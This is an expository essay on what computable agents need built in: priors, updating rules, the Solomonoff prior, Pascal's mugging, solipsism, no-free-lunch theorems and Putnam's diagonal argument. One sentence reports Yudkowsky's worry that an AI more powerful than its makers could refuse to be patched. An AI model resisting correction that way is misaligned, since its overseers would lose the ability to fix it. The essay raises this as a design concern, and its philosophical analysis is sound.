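# Built-in priors and rules in computable agents: solipsism and Pascal's mugging

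## The question and the terms it needs

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information, forms beliefs about the world and chooses actions based on them. When the agent is a computer program, some of its beliefs and actions come from its code rather than from observation. It might start with a set of probabilities, a rule for revising them, or both. Philosophers have long asked what justifies such starting points. The question is also practical for a program, because someone has to write them down and a bad choice can make the program behave absurdly.

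An agent might reason its way into two absurd positions. One is solipsism, the conclusion that nothing exists outside its own mind. The other is Pascal's mugging, in which the agent gives up whatever a stranger asks for because the stranger has made a threat so enormous that even a tiny chance of its being true outweighs everything else. The two problems look unrelated, but they were first discussed together in the comments under a blog post.

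### The exchange of October 2007

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the design and dangers of artificial minds, named the mugging in *Pascal's mugging*, a post of 19 October 2007. The philosopher Nick Bostrom credits him with the name in a dialogue, also called *Pascal's mugging*, in which Pascal hands over his wallet. In Yudkowsky's original version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people.

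The number 3^^^^3 is written in Knuth's up-arrow notation, where each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. 3^^^^3 is 3^^^(3^^^3), which is far larger still.

Hardly anyone would pay the mugger, and Yudkowsky wouldn't either. *Pascal's Mugging* is about what a program would do. A person can use common sense to dismiss the threat, whereas a program has none to overrule the result its code computes. Yudkowsky considered lowering the probability of any hypothesis that takes a great deal of time or memory to compute. This would stop the mugging, but he called it a hack and doubted that explanations requiring more computation really are less likely to be true. An agent that assigned probabilities this way might also decide that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop,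 because a backdrop takes less memory to compute.

A commenter signing as Konrad had already called the puzzle a restatement of the core problem of epistemology. Konrad then replied that everyone has to use some kind of hack, because "something, somewhere has to be hard-coded", and asked how else you would avoid solipsism.

Yudkowsky partly agreed. He answered that the alternative to code is "not solipsism, but a rock", and that you can describe even a rock as hard-coded to be a rock. But he wanted the code to be elegant and to make sense. He argued that patches added as each problem comes to mind are bound to fail once an AI becomes more powerful than its makers and refuses to be patched. In the same comment he told another reader, Andrew, that an agent's initial probabilities have to come from some computable procedure, preferably a good one, because an agent that starts from nonsense will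 not reach sensible conclusions.

Three claims run together in this exchange, and they need separating:

- Every working agent has something built in: a belief, a probability or a rule that it did not infer from data or from its other beliefs.
- Whatever is built in has to deal with solipsism, because otherwise nothing would rule it out.
- A patch against the mugging is no worse than what is already there. (A patch is a rule or restriction that a designer adds to an agent to prevent one particular bad result.)

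Konrad never stated the claim about patches, but the comment's force depends on it. If every agent runs on assumptions it never justified, it seems fussy to reject another for being a hack. Still, you can accept that something must be built in without accepting anything about solipsism or patches. Yudkowsky took roughly this position. He immediately agreed that code is needed, said of solipsism only that leaving the code out doesn't produce it, and refused to treat patches as equivalent to everything else that is built in.

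### Priors and updating

The most important thing an agent can have built in is a prior, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it has any evidence. The standard rule for updating these probabilities on evidence is conditionalization. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it, the agent sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to one.

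Suppose a jar holds 100 coins, 99 of them fair and one with heads on both sides. You draw a coin at random, so the probability that it is two-headed is 1%. You toss it ten times and get ten heads. A two-headed coin was certain to do that, while a fair one had a 1 in 1,024 chance. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance gives 0.01 for the two-headed coin and about 0.00097 for a fair one. When these are scaled to sum to one, the probability that your coin is two-headed is about 91%.

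Somebody who began at one in a million would have reached only about 0.1% after the same ten heads. Somebody who began at zero would stay at zero after any number of heads, because zero times anything is zero. If two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, updating doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities.

In this example the jar supplied the prior. An agent that has seen nothing yet has no jar to get a prior from, and the rules of probability don't supply a prior either. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the case of a researcher who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Whether the researcher should now be more confident that the next one will be black depends entirely on the prior, since some consistent priors raise the probability and others lower it. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors, and they disagree about whether anything beyond consistency makes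 one prior better than another.

A Bayesian agent has two different kinds of thing built in, a prior and a rule for updating it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare the prior to the axioms of a logical system, the content from which you start. They compare the updating rule to modus ponens, the step that takes you from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". An agent may represent its prior as a set of beliefs, but it can carry out the updating rule without having any belief about it.

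### Programs, complexity and the Solomonoff prior

Yudkowsky asked for a computable procedure. Something is computable if a program can work it out in finite time. The usual formal model of a program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what the head does next. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure.

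Most Turing machines do one job, but a universal Turing machine can simulate any other from a coded description of it, much as a laptop runs any program you load. There are infinitely many universal machines because there are infinitely many ways to code the descriptions, and choosing one amounts to choosing a programming language.

With a universal machine fixed, you can measure how simple something is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine print it:

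K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is the universal machine and p is a program. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s. The shortest program for the random digits has to contain the digits themselves, so their complexity is far higher.

The answer depends on the machine, but Hutter's *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2007) explains that changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string. This is because a program for one machine will run on another if you put an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter has a fixed length. The fixed number can be large, though. Rathmanner and Hutter note that any string, however complicated, has a complexity of 1 on some universal machine. Such a machine would have the string more or less built into it.

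In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used program length to build a prior over all computable hypotheses. A hypothesis, in this setting, is a program that outputs the agent's observations. Imagine feeding the universal machine bits from a fair coin. The chance that the coin happens to spell out one particular program of length ℓ is 2^-ℓ, and that is the weight the program gets. A ten-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a twenty-bit program gets 1/1,048,576, so every extra bit halves the weight. To find the probability of a string of observations z, you add up the weights of all the programs whose output begins with z. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, write the sum as

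M(z) = Σ 2^-ℓ(p), over the minimal programs p whose output begins with z

A program is minimal if the machine has read all of it, and nothing more, by the time it prints the last bit of z. Updating on a new observation eliminates the programs that predicted something else, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. Every computable hypothesis starts with nonzero weight, and simpler ones start with more, in the spirit of Occam's razor.

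Nobody can compute this prior. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for a string, you would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and there is no general method for identifying which. Strictly speaking, the Solomonoff prior therefore fails Yudkowsky's own condition. He allows for this in his post by imagining an AI that uses "some bounded analogue" of the prior, meaning a simplified version that a real computer could run.

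Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI starts with a Solomonoff-type prior over all computable environments, updates on what it observes, and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. Neither AIXI nor its prior is computable. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, not as something to build.

### Expected utility and the mugger's offer

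An agent also needs a way to get from beliefs to choices, and the standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs 2014) defines an act's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it. If every life counts equally, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has the same expected utility as saving ten people for certain.

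The agent doesn't have to believe the stranger's story to hand over the five dollars. It only has to find the deaths very slightly more probable if it refuses than if it pays, because it multiplies that difference by 3^^^^3. Under a Solomonoff-type prior, the product stays astronomically large because a very short program can specify a number far too big for the prior's penalty to cancel. So the agent pays, and it would also pay the next person who told the same story.

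The stake in Pascal's mugging is finite, whereas Pascal's original wager offers an infinite reward for believing in God. Yudkowsky thought the wager easy to dismiss because there are endless possible gods with conflicting demands, and one can argue that their infinite rewards cancel. When the stakes are finite, an agent that calculates them has no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

### Solipsism as a hypothesis

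For a program, solipsism is a hypothesis like any other. The agent receives a stream of inputs, such as the bits from a camera, and tries to infer what produces them. The ordinary hypothesis is that the camera is one of many objects in a world, and the bits record a small part of what happens there. Under the solipsistic hypothesis, only the stream exists, or only the stream and the agent's own mind.

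If the two hypotheses predict exactly the same bits, updating leaves the ratio of their probabilities where the prior set it. This gives Konrad's question some force. It is less clear that an agent needs a special rule about solipsism, since a prior designed without solipsism in mind will still give it some probability, possibly a very low one.

Solipsism is also nearly the opposite of the mugger's story. A solipsist believes that far less exists than appears to, while anyone who takes the mugger seriously has to consider that far more might: a computer outside our universe, its operator, and 3^^^^3 people inside it. A prior that strongly penalizes universes that are large and take a lot of computation makes the mugger less credible and solipsism more credible. An assumption that protects an agent from one of these errors may therefore push it towards the other.

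### Caused and derived assumptions

"Built in" can suggest that an assumption came from nowhere or is arbitrary. Yudkowsky had argued against this in another post of the same month, *A Priori* (2007), where the rock first appears. He wrote that you cannot argue a rock into becoming a mind, because a thing needs some working structure before any argument can affect it. A mind that doesn't carry out modus ponens can accept "A" and "if A then B" without ever producing "B". Human brains got this structure from natural selection rather than reasoning, and they can still produce accurate beliefs.

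We can ask what caused an agent to have an assumption, and we can separately ask whether the agent derived it, by inferring it from evidence or from its other beliefs. Evolution caused our preference for simple explanations, whether or not anyone ever derived it. Similarly, a program has its prior because a programmer put it there. The programmer may have derived that prior after years of studying which priors work well, but the program did not, because it started with the prior.

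Having a cause doesn't make an assumption a good one. When a reader suggested that any entity which knew enough would agree that two and two make four, Yudkowsky replied that he could always build a tape recorder that plays "Two and two make five!" forever. The recorder's output has a causal explanation but is still false. Lacking a derivation doesn't make an assumption bad either, since every mind has to start with some assumptions it didn't derive. A programmer would write both the Solomonoff prior and a rule against paying muggers into an agent's code, and the agent would derive neither. If one is a hack and the other isn't, the reason must be something other than having a cause or lacking a derivation.

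## The case that every agent needs something built in

Konrad gave no argument for his claim that something has to be hard-coded, and Yudkowsky's rock illustrates the claim more than it proves it. But three other arguments support it well, though they don't all prove the same thing. Lewis Carroll's regress concerns rules of inference, the no-free-lunch theorems concern learning from data, and Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument concerns what any single program can learn.

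### Carroll's regress

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is a short comic dialogue about one step in a proof by Euclid. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise refuses to accept that Z follows, and challenges Achilles to force it to. Achilles asks it to grant a further premise, C: if A and B are true, so is Z. The Tortoise grants C but still sees no reason to accept Z, so Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, so is Z. When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles has filled most of a notebook. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps so far and expects several million more.

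According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), nobody replied to Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* in his lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. Achilles' mistake is to write the rule of inference down as another premise. Nothing follows from a premise until somebody applies a rule to it, so adding premises can never make up for a missing rule.

You can reproduce the problem in a program. Suppose the program keeps its beliefs in a file, which contains "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet". A loop searches the file for any pair of the form X and "if X then Y" and adds Y, so it adds "the street is wet". If you delete the loop and write its rule into the file as a third sentence, "whenever the file contains X and 'if X then Y', add Y", the program no longer adds anything, because no part of it carries out the third sentence. You could fix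 this with an interpreter that executes such sentences, but the interpreter would have to be built into the program. For the same reason, a program doesn't update its probabilities just because it has Bayes' theorem stored in memory.

Yudkowsky made the same point about minds that lack modus ponens, and in *Created Already In Motion* (2008) he extended it from belief to action. Imagine a mind that labels certain actions "fuzzle" and believes that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle. It will leave the toddler there unless it has a mechanism that sends fuzzle actions to its motor system. Proving to this mind that minds with the mechanism are better will help only if it already tends to replace its own code with code it considers better. An agent that rewrites itself therefore needs a built-in rule too.

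A commenter on that post, Ari, tried to restart the regress by asking whether the mind would need a second mechanism telling it to run the first, and a third telling it to run the second. The reply was that these mechanisms "don't say things; they do things". This seems right, because a processor adds two numbers as a result of how its circuits are wired and doesn't need a further instruction to obey the instruction to add.

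Carroll's regress proves that an agent must run at least one of its rules as a process, not just store it as a sentence. It doesn't prove that the rule is any good. A loop that added X whenever it found Y and "if X then Y" would also end the regress, but it would fill the file with mistakes. The regress also doesn't prove that an agent needs built-in beliefs about the world, since the loop will run on an empty file. Perhaps an agent could start with only rules and learn everything else from experience.

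### Hume's problem and the no-free-lunch theorems

David Hume raised the classic difficulty for this idea in the eighteenth century. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it has always risen before, but Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, present his argument as a dilemma. Deduction can't justify the expectation, because the pattern could stop without contradiction. Experience can't justify it either. The argument that relying on the past will keep working because it has worked so far already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

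Appealing to simplicity doesn't get around this. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky asks why anyone should trust Occam's razor tomorrow just because it worked on past problems. According to an essay on Hume in the journal Glass Bead, settling for mere probability has a similar problem, because if "probable" means "has happened more often so far", you still have to explain why past frequencies will continue.

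In the 1990s David Wolpert proved theorems that made this worry precise for machine learning. A small example shows how they work. Suppose you will see three bits, one at a time, and you consider all eight possible strings equally likely. If the first two bits are both 1, only 110 and 111 remain, each with probability 1/2. The first two bits therefore give you no information about the third, and whatever rule you use to guess it, you have an even chance of being right.

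The same holds for the whole string. Two predictors, a repeater and a reverser, both guess 1 for the first bit. After that, the repeater always guesses that the next bit will match the previous one, and the reverser always guesses that it will differ.

| String | Repeater's correct guesses | Reverser's correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 2 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 2 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
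| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 101 | 1 | 3 |
| 110 | 2 | 2 |
| 111 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Sterkenburg and Grünwald work through an equivalent case, in which you predict on each of three mornings whether your oatmeal will be tasty. A predictor makes one of two guesses for each of seven possible records of the past, so there are 128 predictors. Each is right three times on exactly one of the eight possible sequences of outcomes, twice on three sequences, once on three and never on the remaining one. This is because each sequence gives a predictor a different pattern of hits and misses, and there are exactly eight such patterns.

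Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the general result that if all learning problems are equally likely, all learning algorithms perform equally well on cases outside their training data. He illustrates it with two scientists who have the same set of favourite algorithms. One uses cross-validation, the standard method of testing the algorithms on held-out data and choosing the best performer. The other chooses the worst performer. Averaged over all possible problems, they do equally well. Wolpert shows that an algorithm's expected performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it meets, so an algorithm that does well on some problems must do badly on others.

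An obvious reply is that treating all strings as equally likely is itself an assumption, and a poor one. It assumes that past bits carry no information about future bits, so an agent that uses it cannot learn from them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace the point to George Boole in 1854, and quote the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's description of such a prior as a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future". They also cite a result that a uniform prior over infinite strings of bits gives probability 1 to the string being one that no program could generate. An agent with this prior is therefore certain, before it has seen anything, that its observations follow no computable pattern.

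Rathmanner and Hutter object to the theorems on similar grounds, and add that a world in which general learning is futile contradicts our experience. Hume wouldn't have accepted the second argument, because it uses past experience to establish what the world will be like.

The uniform prior also stops looking neutral when you compare it with other priors. A commenter on the forum post *Justifying Induction* uses the example of an urn that you know contains five white and five red balls. Drawing a white ball lowers the chance that the next is white from 1/2 to 4/9. If you instead considered every mixture from no white balls to ten equally likely, the same draw would raise the chance from 1/2 to 2/3. If you thought each ball had an independent 1/2 chance of being white, which is the uniform prior over sequences, the chance would stay at 1/2. Only the prior differs between the three cases, so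 expecting no connection between past and future is as much an assumption as expecting one.

Wolpert calls the uniform prior a tool for comparing algorithms and doesn't recommend it. He points out that showing the real world isn't uniform wouldn't tell you which algorithm to use in it. He also proves a version of the theorem that averages over all possible distributions of problems, so that if one algorithm does better than another under some distributions, it does correspondingly worse under the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald aren't convinced, because they say the same objection applies to weighting all the distributions equally, which also needs a justification.

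They think a weaker theorem still holds. For any algorithm that takes in only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. The theorem doesn't require a prior over situations. For example, the repeater gets every bit of 010 wrong, while a program that always guesses 0, 1, 0 gets every bit right.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning methods take a second input besides data, a model or a prior, and provably do well relative to that input. These methods therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion that all learning methods are equally unjustified, but somebody still has to supply the model or prior. Once a designer has installed a prior in an agent, the whole agent takes in only data, and there are again situations in which it does badly and a different agent would do well.

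Besides following a rule for processing evidence, an agent that learns has to treat some continuations of what it has seen as more likely than others, and the evidence alone doesn't determine which. This supports a stronger claim than Carroll's regress does, because the claim covers the agent's expectations as well as the steps it carries out.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Even if we ignore patternless strings and consider only those that some program can generate, no single program can eventually learn all of them, as Hilary Putnam proved in 1963.

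Putnam's target was Carnap's inductive logic, which was meant to measure how strongly any body of evidence supports any hypothesis. He treated such a system as a design for a learning machine. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out two conditions the machine would have to meet. For any computable pattern, it must from some point on always give the correct next bit a probability above 0.5. It must also be computable, since otherwise nobody could build it.

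To see why no machine meets both conditions, take any computable predictor and construct a sequence as follows:

1. Compute the probability the predictor gives to the first bit being 1.
2. If that probability is above 0.5, make the first bit 0. Otherwise make it 1.
3. Show the predictor the bits so far and compute its probability that the next one is 1.
4. Choose the next bit by the same rule, and repeat forever.

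The predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 0.5, so it never learns the sequence. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and applying the rule in step 2. Another predictor that used this program would get every bit right.

For example, Laplace's rule of succession sets the probability of a 1 at (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). Before any bits arrive this is 1/2, so the construction starts with a 1. The probability then rises to 2/3, so the next bit is 0. That brings it back to 2/4, so the next bit is 1. Now it is 3/5, so the next bit is 0. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. This pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule never learns to predict it because the rule ignores the order of the bits.

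You could add a special case for alternating bits, but the result would be another computable predictor, and the same construction would produce a sequence it can't learn. This holds however many special cases you add, as long as the result is still a program.

The criticism of the uniform prior doesn't apply to Putnam's argument, which doesn't average over anything. The sequence that defeats the predictor is also far from random, because the program that generates it is only slightly longer than the predictor.

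Carnap replied instead that an inductive logic need only consider laws of finite span, in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of the symbols just before it. Putnam's example was a law that every prime-numbered position is red, and Carnap said no physicist would take such a law seriously. Even if he was right about physicists, a system that leaves out prime-number laws can't learn one that turns out to be true. Carnap was therefore defending a particular restriction, not showing that a learner needs none.

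Putnam believed scientists escape the problem because they keep proposing new theories. At each point, they can use the first theory on the list of those proposed so far that fits the data. They will eventually settle on the true computable theory if somebody proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that this compares a general framework with a specific method. Once you fix a program that decides which theories to propose and in what order, the construction works on that program too. A Bayesian framework is just as open-ended before anyone chooses a prior.

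The Solomonoff prior, which covers every computable hypothesis, learns every computable sequence, but only because it isn't computable. The usual defence, which Sterkenburg (2026) examines in *Solomonoff induction*, is that a program can at least approximate it. A program can approximate the weight of any string from below, with estimates that only improve. But a prediction is one weight divided by another, and Sterkenburg proves that a program can't approximate these predictions from below.

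The proof is a variation on Putnam's. Suppose a program could learn every computable sequence. We feed it 1s until the probability it assigns to another 1 exceeds 0.5, then feed it a 0, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, but the program mispredicts every 0 and so never settles on the right predictions. This contradicts the assumption, so no such program exists.

In practice, an agent has to act at some point, so it needs a way to decide when its approximation is good enough. If the agent can be built, a program must make that decision, so the whole agent is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies. An AI running the "bounded analogue" of the Solomonoff prior that Yudkowsky imagined would therefore fail to learn some computable patterns, however good the analogue was.

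The problem is harder for an agent that has beliefs about general statements as well as about the next bit. Putnam wanted an inductive logic whose language could express scientific theories, so it has to include arithmetic. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine a well-known framework that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. They show that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. If a formula could define them, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. When they weaken the framework to depend on what is provable instead of what is true, arithmetic can define the resulting probabilities, but no program can compute them.

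Putnam's argument proves that for every computable agent there is some computable pattern it cannot learn, and that the agent's design determines which. It doesn't prove that the pattern matters. Nature may never produce that pattern, and an agent that cannot learn it could still predict everything we care about.

### What the arguments leave open

From the fact that every agent has something built in, it doesn't follow that there is one thing they must all have built in. The philosopher Elliott Sober accused Hume of making a similar faulty inference, in a passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss. Sober argued that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. Likewise, one agent might expect repetition and another might expect alternation, so each would have a built-in assumption that the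 other lacks.

Konrad needed the stronger claim to rule out solipsism, and none of these arguments establishes it. The no-free-lunch theorems and Putnam's proof are only about predicting inputs, which a solipsist could do as well as anyone.

The arguments also don't show which starting points are good. A commenter on *Created Already In Motion* objected that having to start somewhere doesn't mean you are starting in the right place. Nor does it follow that all starting points are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by Gordon Belot showing that, by some measures of success, for every computable learner there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and more, so none is best. Sterkenburg advises thinking hard about which bias a learning algorithm has or should have, because the theory of universal prediction doesn't determine which one to use.

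These arguments also don't settle how much an agent needs built in. The built-in part could be a huge catalogue of facts, or it could be very small, as some philosophers have hoped in trying to justify induction from almost nothing.

The arguments also provide no basis for deciding whether to add a patch against Pascal's mugging, since they apply equally to agents with and without one.

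## The case that a very small assumption is enough

In 2013 Yudkowsky claimed that you need "faith" in only two things. The first is that "induction works" has a prior probability that isn't super-exponentially tiny, where induction means expecting the patterns in past observations to continue. The second is that one large ordinal is well-ordered. He wrote that everything else worth believing follows from one or both.

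### Starting from one part in a billion

A learner might be almost certain that its inputs are coin flips, and give a probability of only one in a billion, or about 2^-30, to the hypothesis that they follow some pattern. It divides this probability among the possible patterns as the Solomonoff prior does, so a pattern that takes 20 bits to describe gets 2^-20 of it. If the inputs do follow such a pattern, the true pattern starts with a probability of 2^-30 × 2^-20 = 2^-50, which is less than one in a quadrillion.

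The pattern predicts every bit with certainty, while coin flipping gives each bit probability 1/2. Each bit that fits the pattern therefore doubles the odds of the pattern over coin flipping.

| Ordered bits seen | Odds of the pattern against coin flipping |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2^50 |
| 30 | 1 to about a million |
| 50 | even |
| 60 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 70 | about a million to 1 |

Fifty bits is about six letters of ordinary computer text. If the pattern is noisier and gets each bit right only 90% of the time, the odds still become even after about 94 bits on average.

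This also explains the phrase "super-exponentially tiny". If the prior is lowered by a factor of 2^k, the learner needs only about k more bits to change its mind. A learner that will receive a million bits could start at one in 10^300,000 and still change its mind before the end. The prior is too small only if it is below roughly 2^-N, where N is the number of bits the learner will ever receive. The uniform prior in the no-free-lunch theorems is too small because it replaces the learner's 2^-30 with zero.

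Yudkowsky thought some faith was necessary because of anti-induction, the view that whatever has happened so far is less likely to happen next. But a learner that treats anti-induction as one hypothesis among several will soon drop it. Suppose anti-induction gives each continuation of a pattern a 10% chance and induction gives it 90%. Ten continuations multiply the odds in favour of induction by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. So the learner doesn't need to favour induction at first, as long as it isn't certain that induction will fail.

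### The large ordinal

Yudkowsky's other assumption is for mathematics. Ordinals extend counting past the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω+1 and so on. An ordering is well-ordered if you can't keep stepping down it forever. From ω, for example, any step down lands on a finite number, and from there you can take only finitely many more steps before reaching 0.

Proof theorists match systems of axioms with ordinals. Roughly, if you accept that the matching ordinal is well-ordered, you can prove that the system is consistent. Larger ordinals cover stronger systems, and accepting a large one commits you to all the smaller ones. Since no program can tell in general which systems are consistent, you eventually run out of arguments and have to accept some largest ordinal without one.

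Yudkowsky hoped to remove this assumption by treating the standard axioms of set theory as a hypothesis that gains credibility whenever it survives a test. But he also pointed out that failing to find a contradiction isn't strong evidence of consistency, because it is easy to write down an inconsistent system whose shortest contradiction is far too long for anyone to find. Neither solipsism nor Pascal's mugging depends on this assumption, and the objections to the assumption about induction matter more here.

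### Objections to the list

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that the list was complete. The commenter wrote that if you have to state that induction works, you probably also have to state other things, such as that deduction works.

The commenter Kawoomba asked how the learner can give more weight to the hypothesis that induction works without already relying on induction. Yudkowsky answered that updating is deduction, because Bayes' theorem follows from the axioms of probability. Others then asked why those axioms should govern degrees of belief. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who believes in a prior presumably believes in probability.

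Another commenter, Larks, suggested that deduction and updating were rules of inference and so didn't belong on a list of axioms. Carroll's regress shows why we need this distinction, and it seems the best defence of the list. But it also limits the claim, because although the two assumptions might be all the beliefs an agent needs, the agent must also have rules of inference built in.

A commenter called jacobt raised the strongest objection. Suppose you give 99% to "the sun rises every day until day X" and 1% to the Solomonoff prior. Every sunrise before day X fits the first hypothesis perfectly, so its probability never falls, and the night before day X you are still at least 99% sure that the sun won't rise the next day. Yudkowsky first replied that you would need a new hypothesis of this kind each time one failed. Jacobt pointed out that a single one is enough to disprove the claim of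 rapid learning.

Yudkowsky's second reply was that such a learner makes few mistakes. It predicts sunrises correctly until day X, is wrong once, and then has to abandon the hypothesis. Whenever the learner assigns a probability above one half to something that doesn't happen, the probability of the true pattern more than doubles. If that probability started at 2^-50, this can happen fewer than 50 times, because no probability can exceed 1. Jacobt accepted the claim in this form. Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that an agent can lose everything through a single error, even if the number of errors is limited.

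The assumption is also bigger than one part in a billion suggests, because the learner gives that probability to a prior that ranks every computable pattern. Somebody has to write down that prior, or a computable approximation to it, and choose the programming language that determines whether a pattern takes 20 bits or 2,000 to describe.

Fast learning also does not show that the starting point was reasonable. Chloé de Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, argues that the standard updating rule does not help solve Hume's problem. If you update by this rule, justifying your probabilities at one time justifies them at every other time, so they are as hard to justify after the evidence arrives as before. So the learner's confidence after 70 bits is only as reasonable as its prior.

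### Using a mind to examine itself

Agrippa's trilemma, an argument named after an ancient sceptic, suggests that nothing could make a starting point reasonable. Any chain of reasons seems to stop at something you can't defend, go round in a circle, or continue forever (Christian Feldbacher-Escamilla, *Epistemic Engineering*, 2019).

In his 2008 post on recursive justification, Yudkowsky accepted a kind of circular justification. If asked why he expected the future to resemble the past, he would answer that this expectation has usually worked. He can see why it works if the universe is simple, and how natural selection might have produced a brain that could find this out. Each of these answers relies on the kind of reasoning it is meant to support.

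Yudkowsky thought this was better than ordinary circular reasoning. Suppose a sheet of paper states that everything on it is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. The sheet supports itself, but nothing explains how it could have come to match real helium atoms. Natural selection can explain how brains could have come to reason well, since it would have eliminated creatures that reasoned badly enough. He also thought you should use your whole present mind to question every principle, including the ones you are using, and replace any that fail.

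But a mind with the opposite expectation can do the same. Yudkowsky imagined beings that expect whatever has worked in the past to fail. When you ask why they keep using a method that never works, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" The philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, credits Wesley Salmon with pointing out in 1957 that past failure can support counter-induction in the same circular way that past success can support induction.

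One commenter pointed out that an anti-inductive mind can be comfortable with its principle only while the principle fails. If such a mind, called Jim, plays at a roulette wheel rigged so that he always wins, his way of choosing numbers keeps working. By his own principle, it is therefore likely to stop working. An inductive mind would instead have a reason to doubt induction after a long run of failures.

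We find this difference reassuring, but Jim wouldn't, because he doesn't count past success in a method's favour. Yudkowsky didn't claim to have an argument that would convert Jim. He said the aim was to get as close to the truth as possible, not to win arguments with an ideal philosopher who starts from nothing. Self-examination can expose a prior that fails by its own standards, but it can't show which of two minds is right when each approves of itself.

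### Meta-induction

Schurz looks for a non-circular argument for induction. He builds on Hans Reichenbach, who argued in the first half of the twentieth century that induction is our best means of making successful predictions, even though we can't show that it will work. The flaw in Reichenbach's argument is that something else might work better, such as a genuine clairvoyant, and we can't rule one out in advance.

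Schurz's solution is to apply induction to methods of prediction, which he calls meta-induction. You keep score of every method whose predictions you can see, whether it is a statistical rule, an astrologer or a clairvoyant. You then base your own predictions on the scores, so if the clairvoyant keeps scoring best, you end up following the clairvoyant's predictions.

Copying the current leader doesn't always work. Suppose there are two forecasters, and each is wrong whenever you copy them and right otherwise. You copy the first, who is wrong while the second is right. The second now leads, so you switch and are wrong again. As this repeats, you are wrong every time even though each forecaster is right half the time.

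A weighted average avoids this trap. The weight of each method grows exponentially with its total score. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, a method that is 100 points ahead of another gets nearly 800,000 times its weight. Schurz relies on a theorem from machine learning which guarantees that, for any sequence of events,

best method's average score − your average score ≤ 1.77 × √(ln m / n)

Here m is the number of methods and n the number of rounds, and each prediction scores between 0 and 1. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.085, so if the best method averaged 0.90, you averaged at least 0.815. After 100,000 rounds, the bound is below 0.01.

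The theorem assumes nothing about the world, not even that it contains patterns. But it doesn't guarantee that you will predict well, because if every method you can see predicts badly, you will too. Schurz also avoids Putnam's argument, because he claims only to match the methods you can see, not every possible predictor.

Schurz defends ordinary induction as follows. First, there is a mathematical case for following the methods with the best records. Second, scientific induction has so far had a better record than rivals such as divination, soothsaying and astrology. So we should continue to prefer induction until another method has a better record.

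The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji raised another form of jacobt's problem when he objected that a method which predicts inductively until today and anti-inductively from tomorrow has exactly the same record as induction. Schurz replies partly that nobody has ever used such a method. He also cites a theorem about methods that switch between a given set of basic methods. If the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds, you can do nearly as well as every such method by tracking only the basic ones. Like Yudkowsky's reply to jacobt, this limits your losses over time but doesn't establish what will happen tomorrow.

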